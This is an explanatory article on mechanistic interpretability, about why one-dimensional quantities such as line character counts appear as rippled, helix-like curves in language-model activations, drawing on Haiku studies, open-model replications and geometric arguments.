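# Why one-dimensional quantities embed as rippled curves in high-dimensional activation space

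## Numbers, activation vectors and curves: the background

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and a good prediction sometimes depends on a number that the text never states. For example, source code, old e-mails and court rulings often wrap their lines at a fixed width, so a model has to predict the newlines as well as the words. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. One of their test texts wraps at 50 characters. Its last line already holds 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which takes up ten characters with its space and full stop. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" does not, so the right prediction is a newline.

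The model's input does not include a count of the characters in the line so far. It consists of tokens, which are integer codes for words or fragments of words and are not labelled with their lengths, so the model has to compute the count and represent it internally. To find out how, Gurnee and colleagues took every count from 1 to 150 and averaged the model's activation vectors over many places in their texts where the line had reached that count. The resulting 150 points in a high-dimensional space form a winding curve, something like a helix, rather than a straight line or a set of unrelated directions. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, counts further apart have vectors that point partly in opposite directions, and counts further apart still have similar vectors again.

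### Activation vectors and similarity

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. After each layer, a transformer holds a list of numbers, called the activation vector, for each token. In Gaperon, the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, this vector has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

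Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. The same vector has to represent the character count, the topic, the grammar and the likely next word.

A scalar code is a rule that assigns an activation vector to each value of a single number. The set of these vectors is the code's feature manifold. If the number varies smoothly, the manifold is a curve.

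Two measures of similarity between vectors come up often. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates: a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … . Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If both vectors have length one, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so either quantity can be calculated from the other.

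A similarity matrix lists the inner product or cosine similarity between the vectors for every pair of values. For counts from 1 to 150, it has 150 rows and 150 columns, and the cosine version has ones along the diagonal. Rotating the whole space changes the vectors' coordinates but not the matrix. The matrix of inner products also determines the points up to a rotation or reflection. The curve and this matrix therefore describe the same geometry, though some properties are much easier to see in one than in the other.

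### Probes

The standard test for whether an activation vector x contains a number is a linear probe. A researcher collects vectors for which the number is known, fits weights w and an offset b so that w·x + b comes as close as possible to it, and checks the fit on new vectors. For categories, the probe is usually a logistic regression, which turns weighted sums into a probability for each category. A network layer also mainly computes weighted sums, so if a linear probe can extract a quantity, the next layer can extract it in a single step.

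A linear probe on Haiku's residual stream predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. This is limited evidence about the shape of the representation, because the probe measures only the curve's projection onto one direction. For example, a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) recovers z exactly from the helix (cos z, sin z, z), even though the helix winds around its axis.

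A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls probing correlational for this reason. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about a network's internals on six levels. The claim that information can be read from an activation vector ranks near the bottom. Claims near the top require an experiment that changes the vector and measures the effect on the model's behaviour.

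### Principal component analysis

Researchers mostly use principal component analysis (PCA) to see the whole shape. PCA subtracts the mean from all the points, then finds the direction along which they spread out most, called the first principal component. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on.

The calculation uses the covariance matrix C, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. An eigenvector of C is a direction u that C only stretches or shrinks, so Cu = λu. The stretching factor λ is called the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the points along u. Sorting the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, largest first, gives the principal components in order. The explained variance of the first k components is their share of the total, (λ₁ + … + λₖ) divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Of all flat k-dimensional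 subspaces through the mean, the one spanned by these components also has the smallest total squared distance to the points. For the Haiku counts, six components explain 95% of the variance.

Principal components can also be computed in a second way, which matters more for this subject. It uses the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix, which contains the inner products of the activation vectors after subtracting their mean. Each eigenvector has one entry per value of the encoded number, and multiplying those entries by the square root of the eigenvalue gives the coordinates of all the values along one principal component. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) build their theory on this fact in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. A principal component is thus also a function of the encoded number. As the count grows from 1 to 150, the coordinate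 may climb steadily or swing up and down.

The input to PCA here is a set of average activation vectors, one for each number z. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes the activation vector as a sum, x = φ(z) + η, where φ(z) depends only on z and η is everything else at that token. If η is independent of z, averaging over many tokens with the same z removes the variation in η and leaves φ(z) plus a constant that is the same for every z, so the curve keeps its shape.

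However, this curve is made of averages. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) applied the same method to bracket depth, indentation and other ordered quantities in three open models, and pointed out that averages can lie along a curve even when the individual tokens do not. The tokens behind one average might be widely scattered, or they might form several clumps with the average in the empty space between them.

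### One dimension, or six?

The curve of character counts has an intrinsic dimension of one but occupies about six dimensions. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the curve, and the count alone is enough. The number of dimensions it occupies is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it. A straight wire occupies one dimension, a wire bent into a circle occupies two, and a wire coiled into a spring occupies three, but the intrinsic dimension is one in each case. With enough bends, a curve can occupy every dimension of the space around it.

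Neuroscientists make the same distinction. The joint activity of many recorded neurons is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, but Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* that the activity typically lies on a manifold of far lower intrinsic dimension.

PCA measures only the occupied dimension, so it finds three components in both a spring and a solid ball. Real data contain noise in every direction, and a strict count would return nearly the whole space. Researchers instead count the components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues quote 95% and Bassi and Tomar use 90%, so the same curve can get a different count under each rule. Two-dimensional plots can also hide part of a curve's shape. Earlier plots of the days of the week in the model Mistral 7B showed a ring.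 Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) added the third component in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* and found that the ring weaves up and down along it.

### Superposition

The count uses only six of the residual stream's thousands of dimensions, which must also represent a great many other things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because each feature also affects the readout of any other feature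 whose direction is not at right angles to its own. Shi and colleagues work through the case of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative numbers to zero removes the interference completely. If all three are present equally, the vectors cancel, and no readout can distinguish the result from an empty input.

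Nonzero vectors cannot all be orthogonal when they outnumber the dimensions of their space, so some overlap is unavoidable. For d vectors of length one in m dimensions, the squared inner products between different vectors add up to at least d(d − m)/m, a classical bound that Shi and colleagues restate. With 150 vectors, one for each count, in six dimensions, the total is at least 3,600 over 22,350 ordered pairs. The root-mean-square cosine similarity between different counts is therefore at least 0.40, however a network arranges the vectors.

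The bound leaves open which pairs overlap and with which sign. For unrelated features, the overlap might as well be distributed at random. For a number, it makes sense to put much of it between neighbours, because confusing them does little harm. Mistaking 42 characters for 43 is a small error, but mistaking 42 for 97 would ruin the line break. A line also has only one character count at a time, so two counts cannot interfere by being present together, as two unrelated features can. The only danger is that the model mistakes one count for another.

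### Ripple and ringing

Ripple is a property of the curve's coordinates. The curve bends through extra dimensions, and some of its coordinates rise and fall as the value grows. Ringing is a separate property of the similarity matrix, in which similarity to a given value falls, turns negative and rises again with distance from that value. Gurnee and colleagues describe ringing as the natural consequence of embedding a rippled curve in few dimensions. Ripple alone does not produce ringing; the number of dimensions must also be small.

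A small example shows this. Take five values, and let the similarity halve with every step between them: 1 for a value with itself, then ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16. These numbers never turn negative and never rise, so there is no ringing at all. Now look for five vectors with exactly these inner products, and write them in coordinates along the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix, this time without subtracting the mean first:

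| Value | 1st coordinate | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | −0.08 | −0.38 | −0.31 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0 | −0.49 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.72 | −0.48 | −0.08 | 0.38 | −0.31 |
| 5 | 0.54 | −0.62 | 0.47 | −0.29 | 0.14 |

The first coordinate keeps its sign all the way down its column, the second changes sign once, the third twice, the fourth three times and the fifth at every step. These sign changes are the ripple, and they come from similarities that only fall with distance. The example is realistic, since Karkada and colleagues find that the co-occurrence of dates in ordinary text falls off in much the same way.

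Ringing requires very little ripple. On a flat circle, which occupies only two dimensions, the cosine similarity of two points is the cosine of the angle between them, so it falls to −1 when the points are half a circle apart and then rises again as the angle grows.

Subtracting the mean of the five vectors, as PCA does, changes the cosine similarities of value 1 with values 1 to 5 to 1, 0.14, −0.35, −0.51 and −0.40. The similarity now falls, turns negative and rises slightly at the end. This is a weak form of ringing, which the original code did not have and the mean subtraction introduced.

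There are three candidate explanations for the shape that researchers find in real networks. Gurnee and colleagues argue that it is an optimal compromise between keeping the values of a number distinguishable and using few dimensions to represent them. Karkada and colleagues argue that the vectors get their geometry from the training data, in which words for nearby dates or places occur together more often than words for distant ones. Third, the shape may be partly a product of the analysis, because averaging, subtracting means and keeping only a few components can all alter the observed curve and similarities.

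## What was measured: character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku and similar curves elsewhere

All three explanations have to account for the same measurements, the most detailed of which come from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues first published them in October 2025, with an archival version in January 2026. They removed every newline from varied prose, then wrapped the text to a fixed width, breaking each line at the last word boundary that fit. They did this for 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. Haiku has to infer the width from the earlier lines, and by the third line it predicts newlines in the right places with high probability.

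Using 28 line widths helps separate the characters used from the characters left, because a count of 45 is sometimes nearly the end of a line and sometimes less than a third of the way along it. If every line had the same width, the two would always add up to roughly the same total, and an average over tokens could not separate them.

The count at a token is the number of characters since the last newline, including those in the token itself. The 150 average vectors come from layer 2. They form a helix-like shape in the first three principal components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

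### Why a good linear fit does not mean a line

The linear probe with an R² of 0.985 takes the residual stream after layer 1 as input. A probe could recover the number perfectly from the helix in the previous section because one of the helix's coordinates was the number itself. A probe can do almost as well on a curve with no such coordinate.

Suppose a network placed the 150 counts at equal steps around half a circle, from 0 to 180 degrees, without noise. Each count then has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). The second coordinate rises and falls symmetrically, so it doesn't help a linear probe predict the count. The first falls from 1 to −1, slowly near the ends and faster in the middle. This is not quite a straight line, but a linear fit still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, the same as Haiku's. The match to three digits is a coincidence, since Haiku's activations are noisy and its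 curve bends far more than half a circle. But the example shows that a linear probe can explain 98.5% of the variance in the count even when the curve reverses direction between its two ends.

Gurnee and colleagues started with one-dimensional regression probes and report that this went poorly, partly because they did not yet know which quantities to look for, or at which tokens.

### The 150-way probes and their extra bands

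The later probes use logistic regression to classify the count into one of 150 categories, each with its own weight vector. The root mean squared error is 5 characters. That is coarse for a task in which one character can decide whether a word fits, but the representation sharpens over the next few layers. Six principal components capture 82% of the variance in the weight vectors, compared with 95% in the average activations.

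Each probe also responds to counts other than its own. Gurnee and colleagues averaged every probe's response over the tokens at each true count, which gives a table of 150 rows and 150 columns. The strongest responses lie along the diagonal, where the probe's count matches the true count, in a band that widens as the count grows (called dilation). Two fainter bands lie on each side of it. A probe's response falls as the true count moves away from its own, and then partly recovers.

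The same ringing appears in the cosine similarities of three sets of vectors:

- the average activation vectors for the 150 counts;
- the weight vectors of the 150 probes;
- the decoder vectors of ten sparse features. These features come from a separately trained dictionary that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of ten million, and a feature's decoder vector is the direction it adds.

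This agreement is useful evidence because the methods are quite different. The averages need no fitting, the probes are fitted to tell counts apart, and the dictionary is trained without count labels. If ringing came only from the logistic regression used to fit the probes, it would not appear in the averages.

For the probes, the negative similarities are weaker evidence than they appear, because the fitting method can produce them. Adding the same vector to all 150 weight vectors leaves every predicted probability unchanged, and standard fitting methods choose the version in which the weight vectors sum to zero, or nearly zero. Vectors that sum to zero cannot all have positive inner products with each other, so if neighbouring counts are similar, some distant counts must have negative similarity. This constraint does not require similarity to become positive again at still greater distances,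 so the second positive band needs another explanation.

### Does Haiku use the curve?

In the first of two experiments, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count subspace from the activations at a single early layer by setting each vector's projection onto the top principal components to zero. Then they measured the loss, which is the penalty for giving low probability to the actual next token. The loss rose substantially where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions.

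Removing the six dimensions that carry the count might also damage other information, because superposition allows the same dimensions to carry both. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this is less likely here because nearly every token has a character count, so the subspace is almost always in use and has little room for anything else. The damage was mostly confined to newlines, which also supports this view.

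The second experiment is more precise. It uses the "aluminum" text, where the true count is 42. The researchers subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for some other count c:

x_new = x − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They repeated this for a range of values of c, at three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens of the line. They gave the second-to-last token a count six lower than the last token's to keep the two consistent. If Haiku gets its count from these vectors, a low c should leave room for "aluminum" and a high c should make Haiku predict the newline again. Swapping the vectors did change the line-breaking prediction, even when the swap was limited to the six-dimensional subspace.

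So the six dimensions matter to Haiku's behaviour, but neither experiment shows that the curve's exact shape does. Removing the whole subspace destroys the count along with the ripples, and the substitution moves the activations from one point on the existing curve to another. Neither experiment straightens the curve while keeping the count readable.

### Other quantities with bent curves

Haiku represents other numbers on similar curves. Gurnee and colleagues grouped tokens by length, from 1 to 14 characters, and averaged the embedding vectors in each group, which represent the tokens before any layer has processed them. The averages have a circular arrangement in the first two principal components and oscillate along it in the third. Together, the three components capture 70% of the variance. Row and column numbers in large synthetic tables also produce ringing in the probe similarities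 and a three-dimensional curve shaped like the seam of a baseball.

Modell and colleagues had found similar curves a few months earlier, in other models and for quantities unrelated to counting. Two of their examples use an OpenAI embedding model, which converts a whole text into one vector of 3,072 numbers. The vectors for short texts containing English colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel: red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red. The dates from 1 January to 31 December also formed a loop. Both loops bend through the third component.

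Their third example is the years 1900 to 1999 in the small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They took vectors from layer 7 and used a sparse autoencoder, another kind of learned dictionary, to isolate the part related to years. These vectors form an open curve that weaves through three dimensions. To check the order, they ranked the years by distance from 1900 along the curve and compared the ranking with the calendar. The Spearman rank correlation was over 0.99 and the Kendall correlation was 0.97, so the years are almost always in order along the curve, even though it bends a great deal.

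The vectors' fixed length guarantees some of this bending. The OpenAI vectors have length one, and Modell and colleagues rescaled the GPT-2 vectors to length one too. A straight line meets a sphere in at most two points, so a hundred different vectors of length one cannot lie on a line. They could have lain on a flat circle or an arc of one, so the weaving up and down is a real finding.

The pattern also occurs outside language. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges. Each neuron prefers one orientation and responds less as the edge turns away from it, and together they cover all orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found additional curve detectors that cannot be seen in single neurons. Chris Olah,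 a co-author of both the Haiku and the curve detector work, had predicted that such features would form a rippled loop, and according to Gurnee and colleagues, Gorton then observed the ripples. Adam Yedidia had already found both a helix and ringing in 2023 in GPT-2's position embeddings, the learned vectors that mark each token's place in the text.

### Reproductions in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the original measurements. Sinii and Balagansky ran a similar analysis on open-weight models in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026). They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, fitted a linear probe at every layer, and applied PCA to the average vectors at the layer where the probe did best.

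| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The models with high probe scores have smooth curves with the counts in order. GPT-2's curve is much less coherent, and its four sizes predict only 12% to 20% of the newlines correctly. Size does not explain this, because Pythia-410m is smaller than the largest GPT-2 and gets 64%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect the training data, particularly how much wrapped text it contains. Gemma-3-4B has a low probe score, yet the Gemma-3 models get 64% to 75% of the newlines right, so an R² of this kind is a poor guide to how well a model can count.

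Sinii and Balagansky point out two differences between the open models and Haiku. In the open models, the count is easiest to read in somewhat later layers, never in the first two. Three components hold nearly all the variance in most of these models, while Haiku needs six to reach 95%. The open models usually have a clean helix in the first three components and a less consistent shape in the next three. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the networks themselves, because the open-model text has only one line width. Its averages therefore can't separate the number of characters used from the number left, a problem the Haiku text was built to avoid.

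The helix's period is also suspiciously close to the width of the text, a match that Sinii and Balagansky note. They measured the angle of each average vector in the plane of the first two components and fitted a steady rotation to these angles. One full turn takes 154.7 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 in Qwen3-8B and 155.1 in Gemma-2-9B, so the periods for three models from three companies differ by less than one character. The period most likely reflects the range of counts in the analysis, because principal components of a smooth curve tend to oscillate only a few times over whatever range they cover, as in the table of five values above.

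Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this reading in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They also studied Llama-3.1-8B and got similar numbers: a best probe R² of 0.86 at layer 5, 96.8% of the variance in three components, and one turn per 155 characters. For counts from 20 to 150, an ideal helix with that period accounts for 69% of the variance of the activations within three probe directions. When they extended the range to 300, the figure fell to 18% because the curve does not make a second turn in those three dimensions, so "helix" is only a loose description of it.

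Todd and colleagues calculated the 69% figure over individual tokens, so it is relevant to Bassi and Tomar's worry about averages. In these three directions, at least, most of the variation among tokens follows the curve.

Sinii and Balagansky's evidence is only correlational, but Todd and colleagues tested whether Llama uses the subspace. They measured how many characters early the model breaks a line. At a line width of 150, removing the three main components at layer 5 raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. But removing the three directions from which their probes read the helix did little damage at widths up to 150. The model apparently does not depend on every direction from which a researcher can read the count.

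They also trained Llama to have a cleaner helix, without any training signal from its predictions. Over a wide range of widths, the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. In the controls, training the model to space the counts evenly along a straight line reduced the error to 8.4, and training a single direction to give the count directly reduced it to 7.9. Most of the improvement therefore comes from a clearer count, and the bend reduces the error by about one more character or less.

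A larger Llama has the same kind of curve in a different task. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct several random strings of equal length, between 5 and 49 characters, and studied how it predicts where the next string ends. In the model's attention heads, the parts that compare the current token with earlier ones, one set of vectors encodes the target length and another encodes the current position. Each set lies on a curve, and the two curves line up so that each position's vector is most similar to the vector for the matching length. The three researchers identify this as the geometry found in Haiku. Two of them also worked on the Haiku study, so the confirmation is only partly independent, although the model and the task are both new.

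Bassi and Tomar's results are more mixed. In Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, they found that the first principal component accounts for more than 90% of the variance for both bracket depth and table columns. A curve with that much of its variance in one direction is nearly straight, so this is closer to the opposite of Haiku's curved manifold than to the replication they describe. Their tables have only nine columns, which may be too few to require much curvature.

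In Gemma-2-2B, the average vectors for bracket depths 2 to 10 are almost identical and only depth 0 stands apart, so the main component mostly distinguishes tokens inside brackets from tokens outside them. Explaining 90% of the variance takes two or three components for indentation and between one and four for table rows, depending on the model. It takes four or five for the order of magnitude of a number, with no visible order along them. Bassi and Tomar suggest that a clean one-dimensional code appears when the current token is enough to determine the value. Haiku's character count does not fit this suggestion, because it depends on every token since the last newline and still forms a smooth curve.

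## Three demands on a code for a number: resolution, few dimensions, linear readout

Gurnee and colleagues explain Haiku's curve as a compromise, based on four premises. Later layers must be able to distinguish nearby counts despite noise. The residual stream has a limited number of dimensions, which other features also use. Activation vectors cannot grow without limit, because transformers normalise them. Later layers read a vector through weighted sums of its coordinates. A straight line uses one dimension but packs the counts too tightly. Giving each of 150 counts its own orthogonal direction separates them very well but takes 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions lies between these extremes.

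The premises are not equally good, and codes that look nothing like a smooth curve can satisfy the first three.

### 150 values on a sphere

Suppose all 150 vectors have length one, so they lie on a sphere. The table compares four ways of placing them. The last column gives the difference between a vector's inner product with itself, which is 1, and its inner product with its nearest neighbour. This difference is half the squared distance between the two vectors.

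| Code | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours | Gap in inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half circle | 2 | 0.021 | 0.0002 |
| Full circle | 2 | 0.042 | 0.0009 |
| Three equal harmonics | 6 | 0.090 | 0.0041 |
| Orthogonal vectors | 150 | 1.41 | 1 |

On the half circle, 149 steps share an angle of π, so each step is π/149. The full circle doubles the angle. The third code places count z at the angle θ = 2πz/150 and uses the vector

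x(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)/√3.

The second harmonic turns twice as fast as the first, and the third turns three times as fast. The squared distance between neighbours is therefore about (1 + 4 + 9)/3 times that of the plain circle, so the distance is about 2.16 times as large.

The circle and the three-harmonic curve are both closed, so count 150 sits next to count 1. That suits the days of the year, but a model that confused the start of a line with its end would break lines badly. A real code for character counts has to keep its ends apart, so it can't reach the full distance listed in the table.

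Resolution also requires keeping counts that aren't neighbours apart. Suppose successive counts sit seven steps apart on the full circle instead of one. Neighbours are now 0.29 apart, a sevenfold improvement. But 43 such moves add up to 301 steps, one more than two full turns, so counts 42 and 85 end up only 0.042 apart, and noise that used to shift a reading by one count can now shift it by 43.

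### How fine does the code need to be?

Whether 0.042 is a large or small distance depends on the noise. If noise typically shifts a vector by 0.1 along the curve, picking the nearest point gives an error of about 4.7 counts on the half circle, 2.4 on the full circle and 1.1 with three harmonics.

A network could get the same improvement by reducing the noise. In *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) worked out how noise limits a linear readout. In their theory, each value of a variable has a cloud of responses instead of a single vector, because everything else in the input varies too. They define capacity as the number of values per dimension that a linear readout can handle if every response has to give the right value within a fixed tolerance. Capacity rises as the clouds shrink or occupy fewer dimensions. For spherical clouds,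 the radius matters only relative to the length of the cloud centres, excluding any component that all the centres share.

They also applied the measure to recordings from macaques looking at objects on varied backgrounds. Reading an object's size or position takes fewer dimensions in visual area V4 than in the raw pixels, and fewer still in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage. But the theory places the cloud centres at random, so it does not show whether a rippled curve is better than some other arrangement.

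Gurnee and colleagues explain Haiku's code by arguing that the model must distinguish adjacent counts. But their own probes are typically off by 5, so the code does not meet that demand.

A reasonable reply is that the representation sharpens over the next few layers, and that even a coarse estimate is more useful the finer it is. But if the demand is only for more resolution, that is a reason to bend the curve and doesn't determine how many dimensions it should occupy. Predicting six dimensions, rather than four or ten, would require knowing how much each extra dimension harms the model and how much each gain in resolution helps it.

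The argument predicts that a number with a smaller range needs fewer dimensions. Haiku also represents the number of characters remaining in the line, and this code fits the prediction, because two principal components capture 92% of the variance for values below 40. Haiku's code for token length fits less well, because it covers only 14 values and still bends through three dimensions.

### Why the vectors cannot simply get longer

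A network that represents counts along a straight line could separate them by making the line longer. Gurnee and colleagues object that the vector for count 150 would then have to be enormous compared with the vector for count 1, and that normalisation would undo the gain. Before a layer reads the residual stream, a transformer rescales the vector to a roughly fixed length, which projects every point onto a sphere. A line that misses the origin becomes an arc, which approaches 180 degrees only as the line becomes infinitely long in both directions. The half circle in the table is therefore the upper limit for a normalised line.

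A line with evenly spaced counts does worse than that. Projection onto the sphere squeezes together the points near the line's ends, so making the line longer eventually brings those counts closer together. At the best length, the projected line spans only a quarter turn, and the closest neighbours are about 0.007 apart.

However, normalisation acts on the whole residual stream, and the count is only a small part of it. Suppose the count's part of the vector has length at most 1, and everything else at that token has length 10 in orthogonal directions. The total length then stays between 10 and 10.05. Normalisation divides every vector by almost the same number, so a straight line stays almost straight and the 180-degree limit has no practical effect.

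The case for bending the line still holds despite this objection, because it needs only a weaker premise. Whatever normalisation does to the angles, the count can take up only so much of the total length before it crowds out other information. If the count's part must stay within a ball of radius 1, the longest straight line has length 2, and 150 counts evenly spaced along it are 0.013 apart. A curve made of three harmonics in the same ball puts neighbouring counts almost seven times as far apart.

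### What a dimension costs

Superposition, the usual reason to save dimensions, applies poorly to the character count, because the count subspace is almost always in use and has little room for other features.

A dimension reserved for the count is unavailable for anything else. In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, 150 reserved dimensions would take up 3.7%. A model could spare that for one quantity, but Haiku also tracks the line width, the characters remaining, the lengths of tokens and the rows and columns of tables. This supports the demand for few dimensions, though for a different reason from the usual one.

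Orthogonal vectors have another drawback besides the number of dimensions they need. In a footnote, Gurnee and colleagues remark that such vectors would not be robust to estimation noise. The orthogonal code has by far the largest distances in the table, but it handles uncertainty about the count poorly. Suppose the network's best estimate is an equal mixture of the vectors for counts 40 to 44. With orthogonal vectors, the mixture has length 0.45, compared with 1 for a single count's vector. With three harmonics, the five vectors nearly coincide, and their mixture has length 0.99 and points at count 42. The orthogonal code also places an estimate that is off by two as far from the correct vector as one that is off by fifty.

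### Six dimensions without a curve

Much of the argument depends on this need for neighbours to resemble each other, because without it there are much better codes in six dimensions. For example, there are 240 vectors with four coordinates equal to +½ or −½ and two equal to zero. Each has length one, and any two are at least 0.71 apart. Assigning 150 of them to the counts in any order puts adjacent counts at least 0.71 apart, about eight times as far as with three harmonics, in the same number of dimensions and with the same length.

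This scrambled code satisfies the demands for resolution, few dimensions and bounded length better than any of the low-dimensional codes in the table, but it does not form a smooth curve. Those three premises therefore cannot explain Haiku's shape, even if they are all true. Something must also make neighbouring counts similar, whether uncertainty in the estimate, the way later layers read the code, or the training data. If a network needs a band of similar neighbours and has few dimensions, fitting that band into those dimensions produces ringing.

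### What a linear readout can compute

Each coordinate of a code is a function of the encoded value z, so a later layer can read exactly the weighted sums of these functions, plus a constant, in one linear step. A straight-line code limits the layer to functions that rise or fall at a constant rate. A circular code lets it read a single wave of any height and phase. A code with K harmonics lets it read every trigonometric polynomial up to degree K, meaning every sum of a constant and waves that complete up to K cycles over the range.

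Modell and colleagues use the same idea to explain why a curve should occupy more dimensions than its topology requires. If only z itself has to be linearly readable, for z between 0 and 1, an arc is enough, with one coordinate proportional to z and a second that keeps the vector's length at one. To make every polynomial up to order p readable, the network can use coordinates proportional to 1, z, z² and so on up to zᵖ, plus one more to fix the length. The resulting curve winds through p + 2 dimensions. Their working hypothesis is that networks arrange their representations to make as many functions as possible linearly readable.

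The size of each coordinate matters too. If the coordinate for z² is ten times smaller than the others, a readout has to multiply it by ten, along with its noise. The result can be too noisy to use, even though a linear readout exists.

A more basic objection is that networks also contain nonlinear layers. These set negative numbers to zero, and this is enough to extract any function of a whole number from a straight line. For example,

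max(0, z − 41) − 2 max(0, z − 42) + max(0, z − 43)

equals 1 when z is 42 and 0 for every other whole number. So a straight line needs one extra step, and the hypothesis has to assume that the extra step is costly. In Haiku, this assumption has some support. Attention heads apply only linear maps to the normalised vectors before comparing tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues found that attention affects the count representation four times as much as the nonlinear layers do.

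They also give an example of how the bend helps heads. A head detects that a line of text is about to end by comparing the current count i with the line width k. It applies a linear map to the vector for each number and takes the inner product of the results. If both numbers lie on lines through the origin, the inner product is proportional to i × k, which grows with either number and has no peak where they match. If they lie on circles, the head can rotate one so that the inner product peaks when k is slightly larger than i. Haiku has heads that do this. In the residual stream, the probe vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, but after one such head's linear maps, the best-matching pairs reach almost 1.

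The comparison with a straight line is not quite fair, because a straight line could also provide a crude boundary detector. If each vector has a constant coordinate, so that the codes are (1, i) and (1, k), a linear map and an inner product can compute i − k directly. Since the count normally stays within the width, this score is highest at the end of the line of text, where the head should respond. Haiku uses something similar near its output, where it compares the characters remaining with the length of the next word. The curves representing these two numbers lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and bend only moderately. A flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't, with an AUC of 0.91 on real text (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

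### Singling out values with a threshold

A readout followed by a threshold divides the counts into two groups. On a circle, it can pick out any single count, whereas on a straight line it can only separate low counts from high ones. With count 42's own vector as the weights, the readout is 1 at 42 and 0.9991 at 41 and 43, so a threshold between these values isolates 42. But almost any noise would close this gap of 0.0009. Three harmonics widen it to 0.0041. Broad distinctions are much easier. For example, separating one half of the circle from the other leaves a gap of 0.042 at the boundary.

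With K harmonics, a threshold can pick out any K counts at once. For counts at angles θ₁, …, θ_K, consider the product

(1 − cos(θ − θ₁)) × … × (1 − cos(θ − θ_K)).

Each factor is zero at its own angle and positive everywhere else, so the product is zero at exactly the K chosen counts. The product is a trigonometric polynomial of degree K, so a linear readout can compute it. Geometrically, a flat boundary touches the curve at the chosen points and leaves the rest of it on one side. This curve is called the trigonometric moment curve, and the solid whose corners are points on it is a cyclic polytope. Any K of its corners form a face. In six dimensions, with K = 3, each of the 551,300 ways of choosing three counts from 150 gives a face.

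The limit comes from how many times a readout can cross its threshold. A trigonometric polynomial of degree K has at most 2K zeros in a full turn, and isolating one count takes two crossings. Three harmonics can therefore pick out any three separate counts, or any three unbroken ranges of counts, but never four.

*Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, 2023) used this property to design classifiers that attach several labels to one input, such as diagnostic codes to a clinical note. It also cites a 1965 result that, for vectors without special alignments, the number of different groupings a threshold can produce depends only on how many vectors and dimensions there are. For 150 vectors in six dimensions, it is about 29 billion, compared with 300 for points on a straight line. The scrambled code reaches the same number after a slight nudge to remove its alignments. The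 smooth curve's advantage is that its groupings consist of a few unbroken ranges, such as "35 to 55 characters", which are the ones a model is likely to need.

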